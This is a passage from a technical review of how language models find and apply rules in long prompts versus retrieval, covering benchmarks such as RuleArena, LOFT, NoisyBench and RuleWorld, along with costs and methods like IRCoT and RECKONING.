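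Of the six rule types in RuleWeaver, models did best on rules with a built-in conflict. But of the seven kinds of question, they had the lowest average score, 28.4, on those about which of several competing rules takes priority. This is probably because the text of a rule with a built-in conflict includes both outcomes and makes clear which one applies. When separate rules compete, the model has to work out the order itself.

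Exceptions in RuleWeaver are also part of the rule they modify, so a model that finds the rule also finds the exception. Statutes often put exceptions elsewhere, as Dou and colleagues point out in *DAR*. A search could then return the rule without its exception, as with Bill the ostrich, and RuleWeaver does not test for that. RuleArena comes closer to testing it, because the clause about the higher surcharge is separate from the fee tables, but its prompt always includes both.

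### Failing to find a rule and failing to apply it

RuleArena scores recall and application separately, but a model may leave a rule out of its answer either because it overlooked the rule or because it read the rule and wrongly decided that it didn't apply. The best way to tell these causes apart is to give the model only the needed rules, so that it has nothing to search for. RuleArena doesn't do this, but RuleWeaver tested three models with only the five needed rules, with 100 rules and with all 200.

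Performance generally declined as the number of rules grew, most clearly for MiniMax-M2.7. Its recall fell from 84.8% with five rules to 58.5% with 200, and its score fell from 40.5 to 25.4. The 195 distractors therefore cost it about 15 points. It had already lost almost 60 of the 100 points when the prompt contained no distractors at all. (RuleWeaver has no filler condition, so some of the 15 points may be due to length, although the tax experiment suggests that this share is small.)

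MiniMax left out 15% of the needed rules even when the prompt contained only those five rules, so it is very unlikely to have failed to find them. With 200 rules in the prompt, it left out 41.5% of the needed rules. If omissions of the first kind are as common in the longer prompt, they account for more than a third of the rules it left out there.

About 290 of the 1,056 answers from all 11 models cited all five needed rules. Two thirds of these misapplied at least one cited rule, and 66% failed the criterion for the final answer, compared with 64% of all answers. Citing every needed rule seems to have made no difference to the conclusion. This comparison isn't controlled, because a model can reach full recall by citing many rules, and those answers may be worse in other respects. Across the scenarios, though, the average score correlated more strongly with the share of cited rules that models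 applied correctly (0.66) than with recall (0.20).

In RuleArena, by contrast, accuracy rose almost in proportion to recall on the airline and NBA problems, and no tax answer with recall below 95% was correct. The results probably differ because RuleArena counts a rule as recalled only if the model uses it in its working, while RuleWeaver counts any rule whose number appears in the answer.

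## Million-token prompts: what happens when everything fits

Models already misuse RuleWeaver's 200 rules, which take up very little of their context windows. If models handled a full window as well as a short prompt, a set of up to about 40,000 rules would need retrieval only to save money. Most of the evidence on how well models handle full windows comes from tests with passages, database tables and networks instead of rules.

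### LOFT: whole collections in the prompt

Soon after the first million-token windows appeared, Lee, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared putting all the data in the prompt with using specialised systems (*Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, 2024). Their benchmark, LOFT, has 35 datasets of text, images and audio, in sizes of up to a million tokens.

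In the text datasets, all the questions share one collection of passages. Lee and colleagues first included the passages that answer the questions, then added others at random until the collection reached the right size. Most of the added passages are therefore unrelated to any given question, which makes the right passage easier to find than a rule among similar rules. The prompt contains instructions, the whole collection of numbered passages, a few solved examples and finally the question.

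The main rival was Gecko, an embedding model. To answer questions, Gecko picked 40 passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro read only those. For questions about databases, the rival system translated the question into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and ran the query. These are the results at 128,000 tokens, the largest size that all the tested models could take:

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro with everything in the prompt | Specialised system |
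|---|---|---|
| Finding the right passages (13 datasets) | 77% | 76% |
| Answering questions from passages (6 datasets) | 53% | 52% |
| MuSiQue, where answers take several hops | 55% | 45% |
| QAMPARI, where answers are lists | 44% | 55% |
| Answering questions about databases | 38% | 65% |

Gemini matched Gecko at finding passages without any special training for the task. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were about ten points behind.

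On MuSiQue, one of the six question-answering datasets, a model with everything in its prompt did better than Gecko. The model can read one passage and then look for the next, while Gecko searches once, using only the question, and so faces the problem of finding the rule about ostriches from a question about Bill. On QAMPARI, another of the six, the model has to find every passage that contributes to a list, and Gecko was better at ranking all the relevant passages highly.

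Full prompting did worst on databases, where an answer can depend on many rows. Gemini struggled most with averages and least with counting. An SQL query states an exact procedure and leaves the calculation to a program, much like the Prolog programs that helped models with airline fees in Dou and colleagues' tests.

The parity at 128,000 tokens did not extend to a full window of a million tokens, where full prompting got worse at both finding passages and answering questions. Gemini was also less likely to find passages near the end of the collection. Some of its correct answers didn't depend on the collection. On HotpotQA, another multi-hop dataset, it answered 33% of the questions correctly with no passages in the prompt and 75% with them.

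The parity also depended on the model. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) reports a rerun of 12 of LOFT's text datasets at 128,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B. A retrieval system that searched once beat full prompting on ten of them and tied on another.

### The same problem in a longer prompt

In LOFT, a longer prompt also means more passages to search, so either could cause a drop in accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems and put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and unrelated essays in between.

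The models were also asked, in a separate test, to copy out the evidence and question word for word, to check whether they could still find the evidence. With 30,000-token prompts, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, since essays might distract a model even when it can find the evidence. With 30,000 blank tokens, Llama and Mistral 7B, the other open model, still lost at least seven points on every task. One prompt gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 blank tokens before the question, the model worked out that x2 is 100, then answered that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

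A stricter control hid the filler completely. Du and colleagues changed the attention calculation so that the model gave the filler tokens no weight, a technique called masking. The model could then use only the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, but their positions were still thousands of tokens apart. Accuracy fell anyway:

| Task | Llama, 0 masked tokens | 3,750 | 30,000 | Mistral, 0 masked tokens | 3,750 | 30,000 |
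|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 86.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 32.0% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 86.1% | 84.4% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 62.4% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 51.5% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 49.1% | 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% | 51.8% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 27.5% | 26.9% |

Since masking removes the filler's content, these losses must come from the distance between evidence and question. Du and colleagues connect them to earlier findings that models learn a positional bias during training.

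Distance is only one cause of the loss. When Du and colleagues moved the blank tokens to the front, so that the evidence came right before the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. The blank tokens were not masked, so the models could still attend to them. "Length alone" therefore covers two effects, one from distance and one from the presence of many blank tokens. Du and colleagues did not test a prompt that both masked the blank tokens and kept the evidence next to the question. Both models encode how far apart tokens are, so that prompt should be almost the same as the short one, and the loss should nearly disappear.

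Stronger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens between evidence and question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every addition problem. On arithmetic word problems, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points, while Gemini gained 6.2. The results for Claude are hard to trust. Its figures for addition and programming are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Its score on multiple-choice questions fell to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which may be because it often failed to answer in the expected form.

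Du and colleagues also tried a remedy that uses two prompts. The first asks the model to copy out the relevant text, and the second contains only that copy and the problem. When the first prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this method raised Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on questions about documents. The method is a form of retrieval in which the model does the searching, and it fails if the model copies the wrong text or leaves out relevant text.

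### Why filler did so little harm in the tests with rules

In QMFOLBench, 600 tokens of filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by about one percentage point, and in RuleArena, meaningless text lowered accuracy only slightly. Filler length explains some of the contrast with Du and colleagues' results. Their shortest filler was 3,750 tokens, six times as long as the filler in QMFOLBench. At that length, masking lowered the two open models' accuracy by only about two points on arithmetic word problems, but it lowered Llama's by more than 11 points on multiple-choice questions, so the effect of a given length varies a lot.

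The type of task does not seem to help explain the contrast. Rule problems are most like the addition task, in which a model must pick three numbers from a list of 50. The other 47 are related distractors, and they stay in the prompt even when the filler is blank. That task had some of the largest losses, so one would expect filler to hurt rule problems more than most other tasks.

The choice of model probably matters most. On the addition task, 30,000 blank tokens lowered Llama's score by 48 points but didn't lower GPT-4o's or Gemini's. Qwen3-32B is larger and newer than Llama 3.1 8B, and it writes out its reasoning before answering. Restating the rules while reasoning puts them close to the answer, which may help in the same way as copying out the evidence. QMFOLBench also placed the filler after the problem instead of in the middle of it.

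The results are therefore compatible, but the tests with rules provide little evidence about a full million-token window, because 600 tokens of filler take up less than a thousandth of it.

### Lost in the Noise: similar text does more harm

*Lost in the Noise*, from researchers at KAIST and LG AI Research, tests how well models perform when the extra text is a plausible distraction. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has four versions of each of 2,766 problems from 11 existing datasets. One has no distractors, one adds random documents, one adds random chat histories, and one adds text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, except in one set of mathematics problems.

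These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the seven models on the original problems:

| Task | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini (reasoning puzzles) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TauBench Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

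Random documents lowered Gemini's scores by two to seven points on these tasks, but similar text lowered them by 50 points on both MuSiQue and the customer service tasks. The mathematics problems were an exception, perhaps because a model is less likely to use other text when the problem contains all the information needed to solve it.

The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is for the weakest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B. It compares harmonic means, which give very low scores a lot of weight. Much of the drop comes from the model's score on the retail tasks, which fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the model's score falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

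Some of the similar texts may also have made questions ambiguous, because a language model checked that they left the correct answer unchanged, rather than a theorem prover as in QMFOLBench. The effect of similar text also differed greatly between models. On MultihopRAG, another multi-hop dataset, it lowered Gemini's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4.

The researchers used an embedding model to measure how similar each distractor was to its question, then sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, the models wrote more reasoning and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were probably reacting to the distractors' content. The groups mix random documents, chats and purpose-written text, which differ in more than similarity. But in another test, combining several types of distractor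 did more harm than any single type at the same total length, which also suggests that content matters more than length.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more accurate. The researchers generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained similar text, the longer answers were less accurate in every dataset they tested. In QMFOLBench, by contrast, turning reasoning on helped most when there were many distractors. Both results can be true, because written reasoning may help a model reject distractors, while its longest attempts tend to be those in which it is already going wrong.

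Giving a model a search tool and a calculator raised its scores on the original problems but lowered them when the prompt contained distractors. The models relied too readily on the distractors, and early mistakes carried over into later steps.

### Rewarding a model for using the right passage

The same researchers tried to train models to resist distractors using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward normally depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it by guessing or from memory. Their Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) adds a second reward if the model copies or paraphrases the helpful passage in a marked part of its reasoning. Another language model compares that part with the correct passage.

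They compared RARE with three alternatives. One was a prompt based on LOFT's, another was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and the third was reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer. The table gives harmonic means over the 11 datasets when the distractors resembled the question:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
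| No change | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the passage | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Prompting did little for the two Qwen models. Fine-tuning made them much worse, which the researchers attribute to the models losing abilities they already had. RARE gave the best result for all three models. In the two smaller ones, though, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and the reward for using the right passage added only about two points.

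The paper reports a much larger gain of 55% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but that figure seems to be a mistake. The 11 scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.6, not the printed 55.5, so the gain is about 25%. RARE still added more with random documents than with similar text, and it also improved scores on problems without distractors.

### Chaining across a million tokens in 2026

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones use long prompts much better. One test, GraphWalks, fills the prompt with a long list of links between points in a network. A link from A to B works like the rule "if A, then B". In one type of question, Parents, the model must list every point that links directly to a given point. This takes a single hop, but the links can be anywhere in the list. In the other, BFS (breadth-first search), the model starts from a given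 point and follows links for several hops.

The website Agentpedia gives scores for two of Anthropic's 2026 models from a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. They are F1 scores, which give partial credit for incomplete lists:

| Question type and prompt length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256,000 tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| BFS, a million tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 |

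With a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents questions, which require finding links scattered through the prompt. It scored 18 points lower on BFS questions, which require chaining those links. Finding a rule by its wording therefore no longer seems to be the main difficulty for such a model, even at this length. Its BFS score was also nearly 12 points lower with a million tokens than with 256,000, although a bigger network may also make the questions harder.

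Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which may do better. But GraphWalks is simpler than most rule sets. Each link has one condition and no exceptions, and each point keeps the same name throughout, so a model never has to recognize when differently worded statements are about the same thing.

### The cost with and without caching

Long prompts have become cheaper as well as more useful. In October 2025, Anthropic offered a million-token window only on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and charged double for input when a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, newer models don't have this surcharge. OpenAI still charges extra for long prompts, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than its predecessor, and that cache reads fell from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens.

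Reading a cache is cheap, but storing the text in the first place costs more than ordinary input. Anthropic charges twice the normal input price to store text for an hour. For GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList gives a price of $20 per million tokens for 12 hours, which the surcharge for long prompts doubles. For a rule set of 800,000 tokens, or about 40,000 rules, the input costs are:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
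|---|---|---|
| Each question without caching | $6.40 | $12.80 |
| First question with caching | $12.80 (stored for 1 hour) | $32.00 (stored for 12 hours) |
| Each later question | $0.16 | $0.64 |
| 100 questions with caching | $28.64 | $95.36 |

Without caching, the same 100 questions would cost $640 with Fable 5.2 and $1,280 with Astra. Anthropic also halves its prices for users who can wait for their answers, which would bring an uncached question down to $3.20.

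Caching requires the rules to come before the question, and that order also seems to improve accuracy. When Lee and colleagues moved the question to the start of LOFT's prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score fell from 64% to 51%.

With a cached rule set, the model's reasoning can cost more than its prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 12,500 tokens per problem in QMFOLBench, which would cost 50 cents at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. Reading all 40,000 rules from the cache adds 16 cents, while reading 20 retrieved rules adds a third of a cent. Retrieval would therefore save about a quarter of the cost of each question, provided the model reasons for the same length either way. But if questions arrive only once a day, the cache expires between them, and including all the rules costs $6.40 in input for each question.

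## RuleWorld, 2026: prompting and retrieval from 100 to 10,000 rules

Full prompting has become affordable, but it may not give better answers than retrieval. Yu and colleagues compared the two using RuleWorld, which contains 4.94 million invented rules about happy creatures and burning forests. They asked the same kinds of question with rule sets of 100 to 10,000 rules, first with every rule in the prompt and then with only the rules that a search returned.

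### An invented world

A program wrote the rules by combining lists of creatures, attributes, actions, places and states. Adjectives multiplied the lists, so there are tiny cats and huge cats, and a creature can be deeply starving or completely starving. Typical rules are:

- If A is a tiny cat, it has 4 strong horns.
- If A chases B, B will enter the bridge.
- If A is in the desert, A will be slightly disappointed.
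- If A is deeply hungry, A will lose 1 crystalline tongue.
- If A loses 1 strong fin, A will drop 2 mineral furs.

About 1.88 million rules are like the first one and 3.05 million are like the fourth. The other types total only 4,621 rules, but they supply most of the links in a chain.

Every question uses the same abstract rules and supplies its own facts. Because the rules go against common sense, a model can't answer from memory, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro could for a third of the HotpotQA questions in LOFT. The program also removed rules that contradicted each other or gave a second way to reach the same result. RuleWorld therefore has no exceptions like the one that Bill, an ostrich, can't fly.

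Each rule comes in English and in logical notation, such as Big_fox(A) ⇒ Has(Ashen_frost, 7). Yu and colleagues ran every test in both formats, and the scores below are averages of the two unless otherwise noted.

There are three types of question:

- **Single-rule questions** need one rule, for example to find how many mystic flames a huge goat has.
- **Parallel questions** join up to four unrelated questions in one sentence and need two to eight rules. One part might ask how many warm teeth a medium owl has after it becomes completely satisfied. One rule gives the owl 9 warm teeth and another takes away 3, so the answer to that part is 6.
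- **Multi-hop questions** need a chain of two to four hops.

Counting each number of rules and each number of hops separately, this makes 11 tasks, of which seven are parallel and three are multi-hop.

### The fox in the garden

One multi-hop question asks how many ashen frosts a big fox has when it is in a celestial garden. It needs four rules, here in plain English:

1. Anything in a celestial garden is deeply starving.
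2. Anything that is deeply starving drops 3 forbidden voids.
3. Anything that loses a forbidden void drops 2 ashen frosts.
4. A big fox has 7 ashen frosts.

The garden makes the fox starve, a starving fox loses 3 forbidden voids, and for each void lost it also loses 2 ashen frosts. The answer after these three hops is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1.

A model with all four rules in its prompt answered 7. It had found the rule about the fox and ignored the garden. A perfect reasoner would also answer 7 if a search had missed any one of the first three rules, because the remaining rules would not reduce the fox's frosts, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the search or the reasoning failed.

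The question shares "celestial garden" with rule 1, "ashen frosts" with rules 3 and 4, and "big fox" with rule 4. It shares no distinctive word with rule 2, which connects "starving" to "forbidden voids". Outside rule 2, those terms appear only in the other needed rules.

### Full prompting with 100 and 1,000 rules

Each condition had 50 questions per task in each format, or 1,100 questions in total. Answers to parallel questions could earn partial credit, so three correct parts out of four scored 75%, but an answer with the wrong number of parts scored zero.

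The paper averages these scores in two ways. In its results for Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model used in most of the experiments, multi-hop tasks make up half of the average, and the model scored 45.2% with 100 rules and 30.3% with 1,000. When comparing models, the paper weights the three question types equally. The table uses equal weights throughout, which raises Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 55% and 40%.

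| Model | All types, 100 rules | All types, 1,000 rules | Multi-hop, 100 rules | Multi-hop, 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 77.6% | 78.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.7% | 72.8% | 59.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.0% | 68.0% | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.9% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% | 51.3% | 73.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 40.1% | 19.3% | 6.7% |

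Every model lost at least 10 points between 100 and 1,000 rules, so the damage starts long before a million-token window is full.

For the strongest models, most of the loss was on multi-hop questions, which require a chain of lookups. Claude's multi-hop score fell by 21 points, while its score on parallel questions fell only from 91.2% to 88.6%. A parallel question names each creature and attribute the model has to look up, but in a multi-hop question the model has to find out what to look up next, and a larger rule set contains more rules it could follow by mistake.

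Qwen3-32B's score fell the most, as it did when distractors were added in QMFOLBench. It was within three points of GPT-5.5 with 100 rules but more than 20 points behind with 1,000. That gap would have been hard to predict from a test with a small rule set.

### Results with only the needed rules

Yu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 only the rules that each question needed. The models then averaged between 74% and 90% over the 11 tasks, depending on the model and the format. With 1,000 rules, they averaged between 46% and 67%. Selecting exactly the needed rules would therefore help all three models, and Qwen3-32B would gain at least 25 points.

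With 100 rules, the scores ranged from 77% to 88%, all above the lowest score with only the needed rules. So in at least one case, removing more than 90 distractors did not help. Distractors may do less harm here than in QMFOLBench, where 20 were enough to hurt most models, because QMFOLBench's distractors all share terms with the proof, while few of 100 rules from such a large invented world are likely to connect to any particular chain. If so, a search only has to cut the rule set to about a hundred, provided that it keeps all the needed rules and the others are mostly unrelated. The second condition is hard to meet because a search picks rules that resemble the question.

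Some of the remaining errors are failures to apply a rule. In one case, a tiny crocodile has 8 crimson essences and gains 3 celestial fins, each of which brings 2 more essences. The model counted the fins as a single gain and answered 10 instead of 14.

Another case is less clearly an error. A medium duck has 10 muddy livers, and a chain of rules implies that it will "get" 2 eternal souls. Under another rule, anything that "gains" 1 eternal soul gets 3 muddy livers. The expected answer is 10 + 2 × 3 = 16. The model answered 10, on the grounds that the duck gets souls but does not gain them. The prompt tells the model to answer from the rules but doesn't explain that the two verbs mean the same thing.

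Disputes over wording probably lower the multi-hop scores in particular, because many chains include rules with disputed wording. But these disputes can't explain why scores fell between 100 and 1,000 rules, since the wording was the same at both sizes.

### Retrieval with the 7B model

For the retrieval tests, Yu and colleagues used BM25, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and a hybrid that merged their rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. None of the three had been trained on RuleWorld. Each search returned 100 rules, and Qwen2.5-7B answered from those.

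The hybrid had the best average accuracy at every size. This table uses the average in which multi-hop tasks count for half:

| Rules in the set | Full prompting | Hybrid search | Recall at 100, logical notation | Recall at 100, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.2% | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| 500 | 35.2% | 31.5% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 30.3% | 28.6% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| 2,000 | 25.9% | 27.1% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
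| 5,000 | not tested | 22.9% | 57.5% | 63.7% |
| 10,000 | not tested | 19.4% | 50.2% | 58.8% |

Full prompting stops at 2,000 rules because the researchers' graphics processors ran out of memory.

With 1,000 rules, retrieval was no better than full prompting, even though it shortened the prompt by nine tenths. The 1.7-point gap is well within the margins of error, which are 2.5 points for full prompting and 2.9 for the hybrid. The same model scored 45.2% when given 100 rules that were certain to include the needed ones. Its score was about 17 points lower when a search chose the 100 rules, and about 15 points lower when all 1,000 were in the prompt. Retrieval removed most of the distractors but also more than a fifth of the needed rules, and for this model the two effects roughly cancelled out.

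The two methods nearly tied overall, but their scores differed by question type. On parallel questions that needed five to eight rules, the hybrid scored 33% and full prompting 27%. On two-hop questions, the hybrid scored 8% and full prompting 17%. Retrieval worked better when the question named everything the model had to look up, and worse when one rule led to the next. Neither method scored above 3% on longer chains.

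At 10,000 rules, the hybrid missed between two fifths and half of the needed rules. One missing rule spoils only part of a parallel question but breaks a whole chain. The hybrid averaged just over 1% on multi-hop questions at this size, partly because the 7B model is weak at chaining. Even with 100 rules and none missing, the model scored at most 12% on chains of three or four hops.

### Why the search missed so many rules

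Yu and colleagues blame a mismatch in meaning between questions and abstract rules. Rule 2 in the fox example fits this explanation, because nothing in the question points to it.

Single-rule questions suggest that the search also fails when too many rules resemble the question, not only when the right rule shares too little with it. The question about the huge goat and its mystic flames uses almost the same words as the rule that answers it. Even so, the hybrid's score on single-rule questions fell from 76% with 500 rules to 52% with 10,000. The questions were still as close in meaning to their rules, but there were more competing rules, and in RuleWorld a competing rule can differ by one adjective. A rule about a tiny goat's mystic flames is useless for a question about a huge goat, but an embedding model is likely to give it a vector very similar to that of the huge goat's rule.

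Two other papers propose ways to bring questions and rules closer together. *Improve Rule Retrieval and Reasoning with Self-Induction and Relevance ReEstimate* (2025) describes the same gap between concrete facts in a question and abstract rules. Its method has a language model guess the relevant rule and adds the guess to the search query. A second step checks whether the facts in the question could satisfy each retrieved rule. For the fox, a model could guess that being in a celestial garden puts a creature in some state. It could not guess that the state is "deeply starving", because the rules are arbitrary, so the query would still lack the words that lead to rule 2. Real rules are more predictable, so the model's guesses should be more useful there.

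*RIMRULE* (2026), which covers rules for AI agents that use software tools, converts both rules and queries into fields with a fixed vocabulary before comparing them. This removes much of the variation in wording that causes errors in general-purpose embedding models. RuleWorld's logical notation also has a fixed vocabulary, but recall at 10,000 rules was lower with rules in that notation than in English, probably because the questions were still in English.

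If a system also translated the question, it might not need a similarity score. An ordinary database could look up every rule whose condition is "celestial garden", then every rule whose condition is "deeply starving", and continue until it reached "ashen frosts". Yu and colleagues did not test this. The method would suit RuleWorld far better than a real policy, because RuleWorld always uses the same name for the same thing.

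### Searching again after each step

The text-based alternative is to search repeatedly, using each conclusion to find the next rule. Yu and colleagues tried two such methods on 10,000 rules, with the same 7B model and hybrid search.

The first, IRCoT, comes from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*. It works in a loop:

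1. Search with the question as the query.
2. Have the model read the results and write one sentence of reasoning.
3. Search again with that sentence as the query, and add the new results to the old ones.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the model states an answer or reaches a limit.

The example question is which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The first search finds a page about the ride that does not mention the country. The model then writes that Mack Rides made it, and a search with that sentence finds the company's page.

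On four sets of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia-style text, IRCoT with GPT-3 found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search. Answer scores rose by about 7 to 13 points on three of the sets. On the fourth, better retrieval did not improve the answers, probably because GPT-3 already knew many of them.

The second method, ReAct, gives the model more freedom. The model alternates between reasoning and actions, which here are searches using queries it writes itself.

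Neither method helped on RuleWorld:

| Method, 10,000 rules | Accuracy | Needed rules ranked at the top |
|---|---|---|
| One hybrid search | 19.4% | 21.8% |
| IRCoT | 20.0% | 27.7% |
| ReAct | 18.0% | 19.5% |

The last column is a strict form of recall. If a question needs four rules, it counts how many of them are in the top four places. IRCoT improved this measure by about six points, but its accuracy hardly changed. The differences in accuracy are all within the 2.9-point margin of error for the single search.

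Several things may explain the contrast with Wikipedia. "Mack Rides" is a rare name that leads to one company, whereas a conclusion such as "the fox is deeply starving" probably matches many rules, one for each attribute that starving affects. Nothing in that sentence shows that the rule about forbidden voids is the one needed. To recognize it, the model must also know that losing forbidden voids makes a creature lose ashen frosts, which it can learn only by searching from the other end of the chain.

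The gain in recall also depends on the model that writes the queries. It shrank to between 3.5 and 14.3 points when Trivedi and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL. Qwen2.5-7B is newer but smaller, and it can hardly follow RuleWorld's longer chains even when the prompt contains every rule, so it is unlikely to write the right intermediate conclusion when some rules are missing.

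The design of the test also left less room for repeated searches to improve results. Seven of the 11 tasks are parallel, so they have no later hop for a second search to find. Each method could search four times and receive 100 rules each time, but the model answered from a final selection of only 100, so a distractor from one round could displace a useful rule from another.

### A stronger model with 10,000 rules

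Yu and colleagues tested retrieval only with the 7B model and tested the stronger models only with full prompting, up to 1,000 rules. The paper therefore has no result for a strong model with 10,000 rules, the case most readers in late 2026 would want to know about.

A stronger model would surely score above 19% with the same search results, because it would make fewer mistakes with the rules it received. But it could not apply the 41% to 50% of needed rules that the search missed. Unless it guessed well, its accuracy would probably be at most about 50% to 60%, and much lower on chains.

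Full prompting might well do better than that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 11 points when the rule set grew from 100 to 1,000 rules. If it lost another 11 points going to 10,000, it would score about 67%. The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 about 62% and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 52%, but Qwen3-32B only 21%. These are extrapolations from two sizes, and the losses could easily accelerate, but they suggest that the better method depends on the model. A model that tolerates distractors well may do better with the whole rule set than with a poor search, which other models may still need.

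The experiment was feasible. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the model has a million-token context window in beta and costs from $3 per million input tokens. Ten thousand rules would take roughly 200,000 tokens, so the input would have cost about 60 cents per question, or $660 for all 1,100 questions, even without caching.

A middle option is to return more than 100 rules. In a set of 1,000, the hybrid ranked the needed rule in the top tenth nearly 78% of the time. If the 10,000-rule set has a similar mix, the needed rule should be in the top tenth about as often, so a search that returned 1,000 rules should find about 78% of the needed ones instead of 55%. A strong model can read 1,000 rules with a moderate loss of accuracy, and the prompt would be only 20,000 tokens long. The 7B model, which lost a third of its accuracy between 100 and 1,000 rules, would gain much less.

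The 19% also may not apply to retrieval in general because it came from off-the-shelf searches. DynaRule, a system that Yu and colleagues trained on RuleWorld questions, reached 57% at 10,000 rules with the same 7B model, so poor rule selection caused much of the loss.

RuleWorld's arbitrary rules also make retrieval unusually hard for an embedding model, which could at least associate payroll with employees in a real policy. But RuleWorld is easier for the language model to reason over than a real policy, because its rules are short, have no exceptions, and always use the same names for things.

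Individual scores are also imprecise, since with 50 questions per task and format, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Some figures for the strongest models are also odd. In logical notation, Claude's accuracy on two-rule questions rose from 62% with 100 rules to 83% with 1,000. Fifty questions with one answer each can produce only even percentages, yet with 1,000 rules GPT-5.5 scored 31.5% on three-hop questions and Claude scored 41% on two-hop ones. Those two models probably answered a different number of questions from the others, which makes small differences between models unreliable. The large drops on multi-hop questions, which all six models in the first table share, are much more reliable.

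The largest rule set in any test had 10,000 rules, out of 4.94 million in the full collection. The questions drew on a subset of 100,235. The full collection is too large to put in a prompt, so results would depend on which rules are selected. Between 1,000 and 10,000 rules, the hybrid's recall at 100 fell by about seven points with each doubling of the rule set, and it would take about nine more doublings to reach the full collection.

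## DynaRule and related systems: rules stored inside the model

Full prompting and text retrieval both give the model its rules as text. The alternative is to store the rules inside the model. DynaRule, which reached 57% on 10,000 of RuleWorld's rules, stores them among the vectors that the model's attention layers use. An earlier system, RECKONING, stored them in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

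### RECKONING: learning the rules before answering

A language model's weights hold traces of an enormous amount of text. Nearly all of it is irrelevant to any one question, but this seems to do little harm. Distractors, meaning irrelevant statements in the prompt, do much more harm. In *RECKONING*, Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023) trained the small model GPT-2 to answer ProofWriter questions from its prompt, and its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.9% when the prompt included distractors. They therefore tried moving the facts and rules from the prompt into the weights.

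Their method has two loops. The inner loop takes a copy of the model and trains it briefly on the facts and rules *K* of one problem. Each step changes the weights θ slightly, in the direction that makes the model better at predicting that text:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − α ∇L(θₙ, K)

Here L measures the model's errors in predicting *K*, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and α is the step size. After a few steps, the model receives only the question and has to answer from its new weights.

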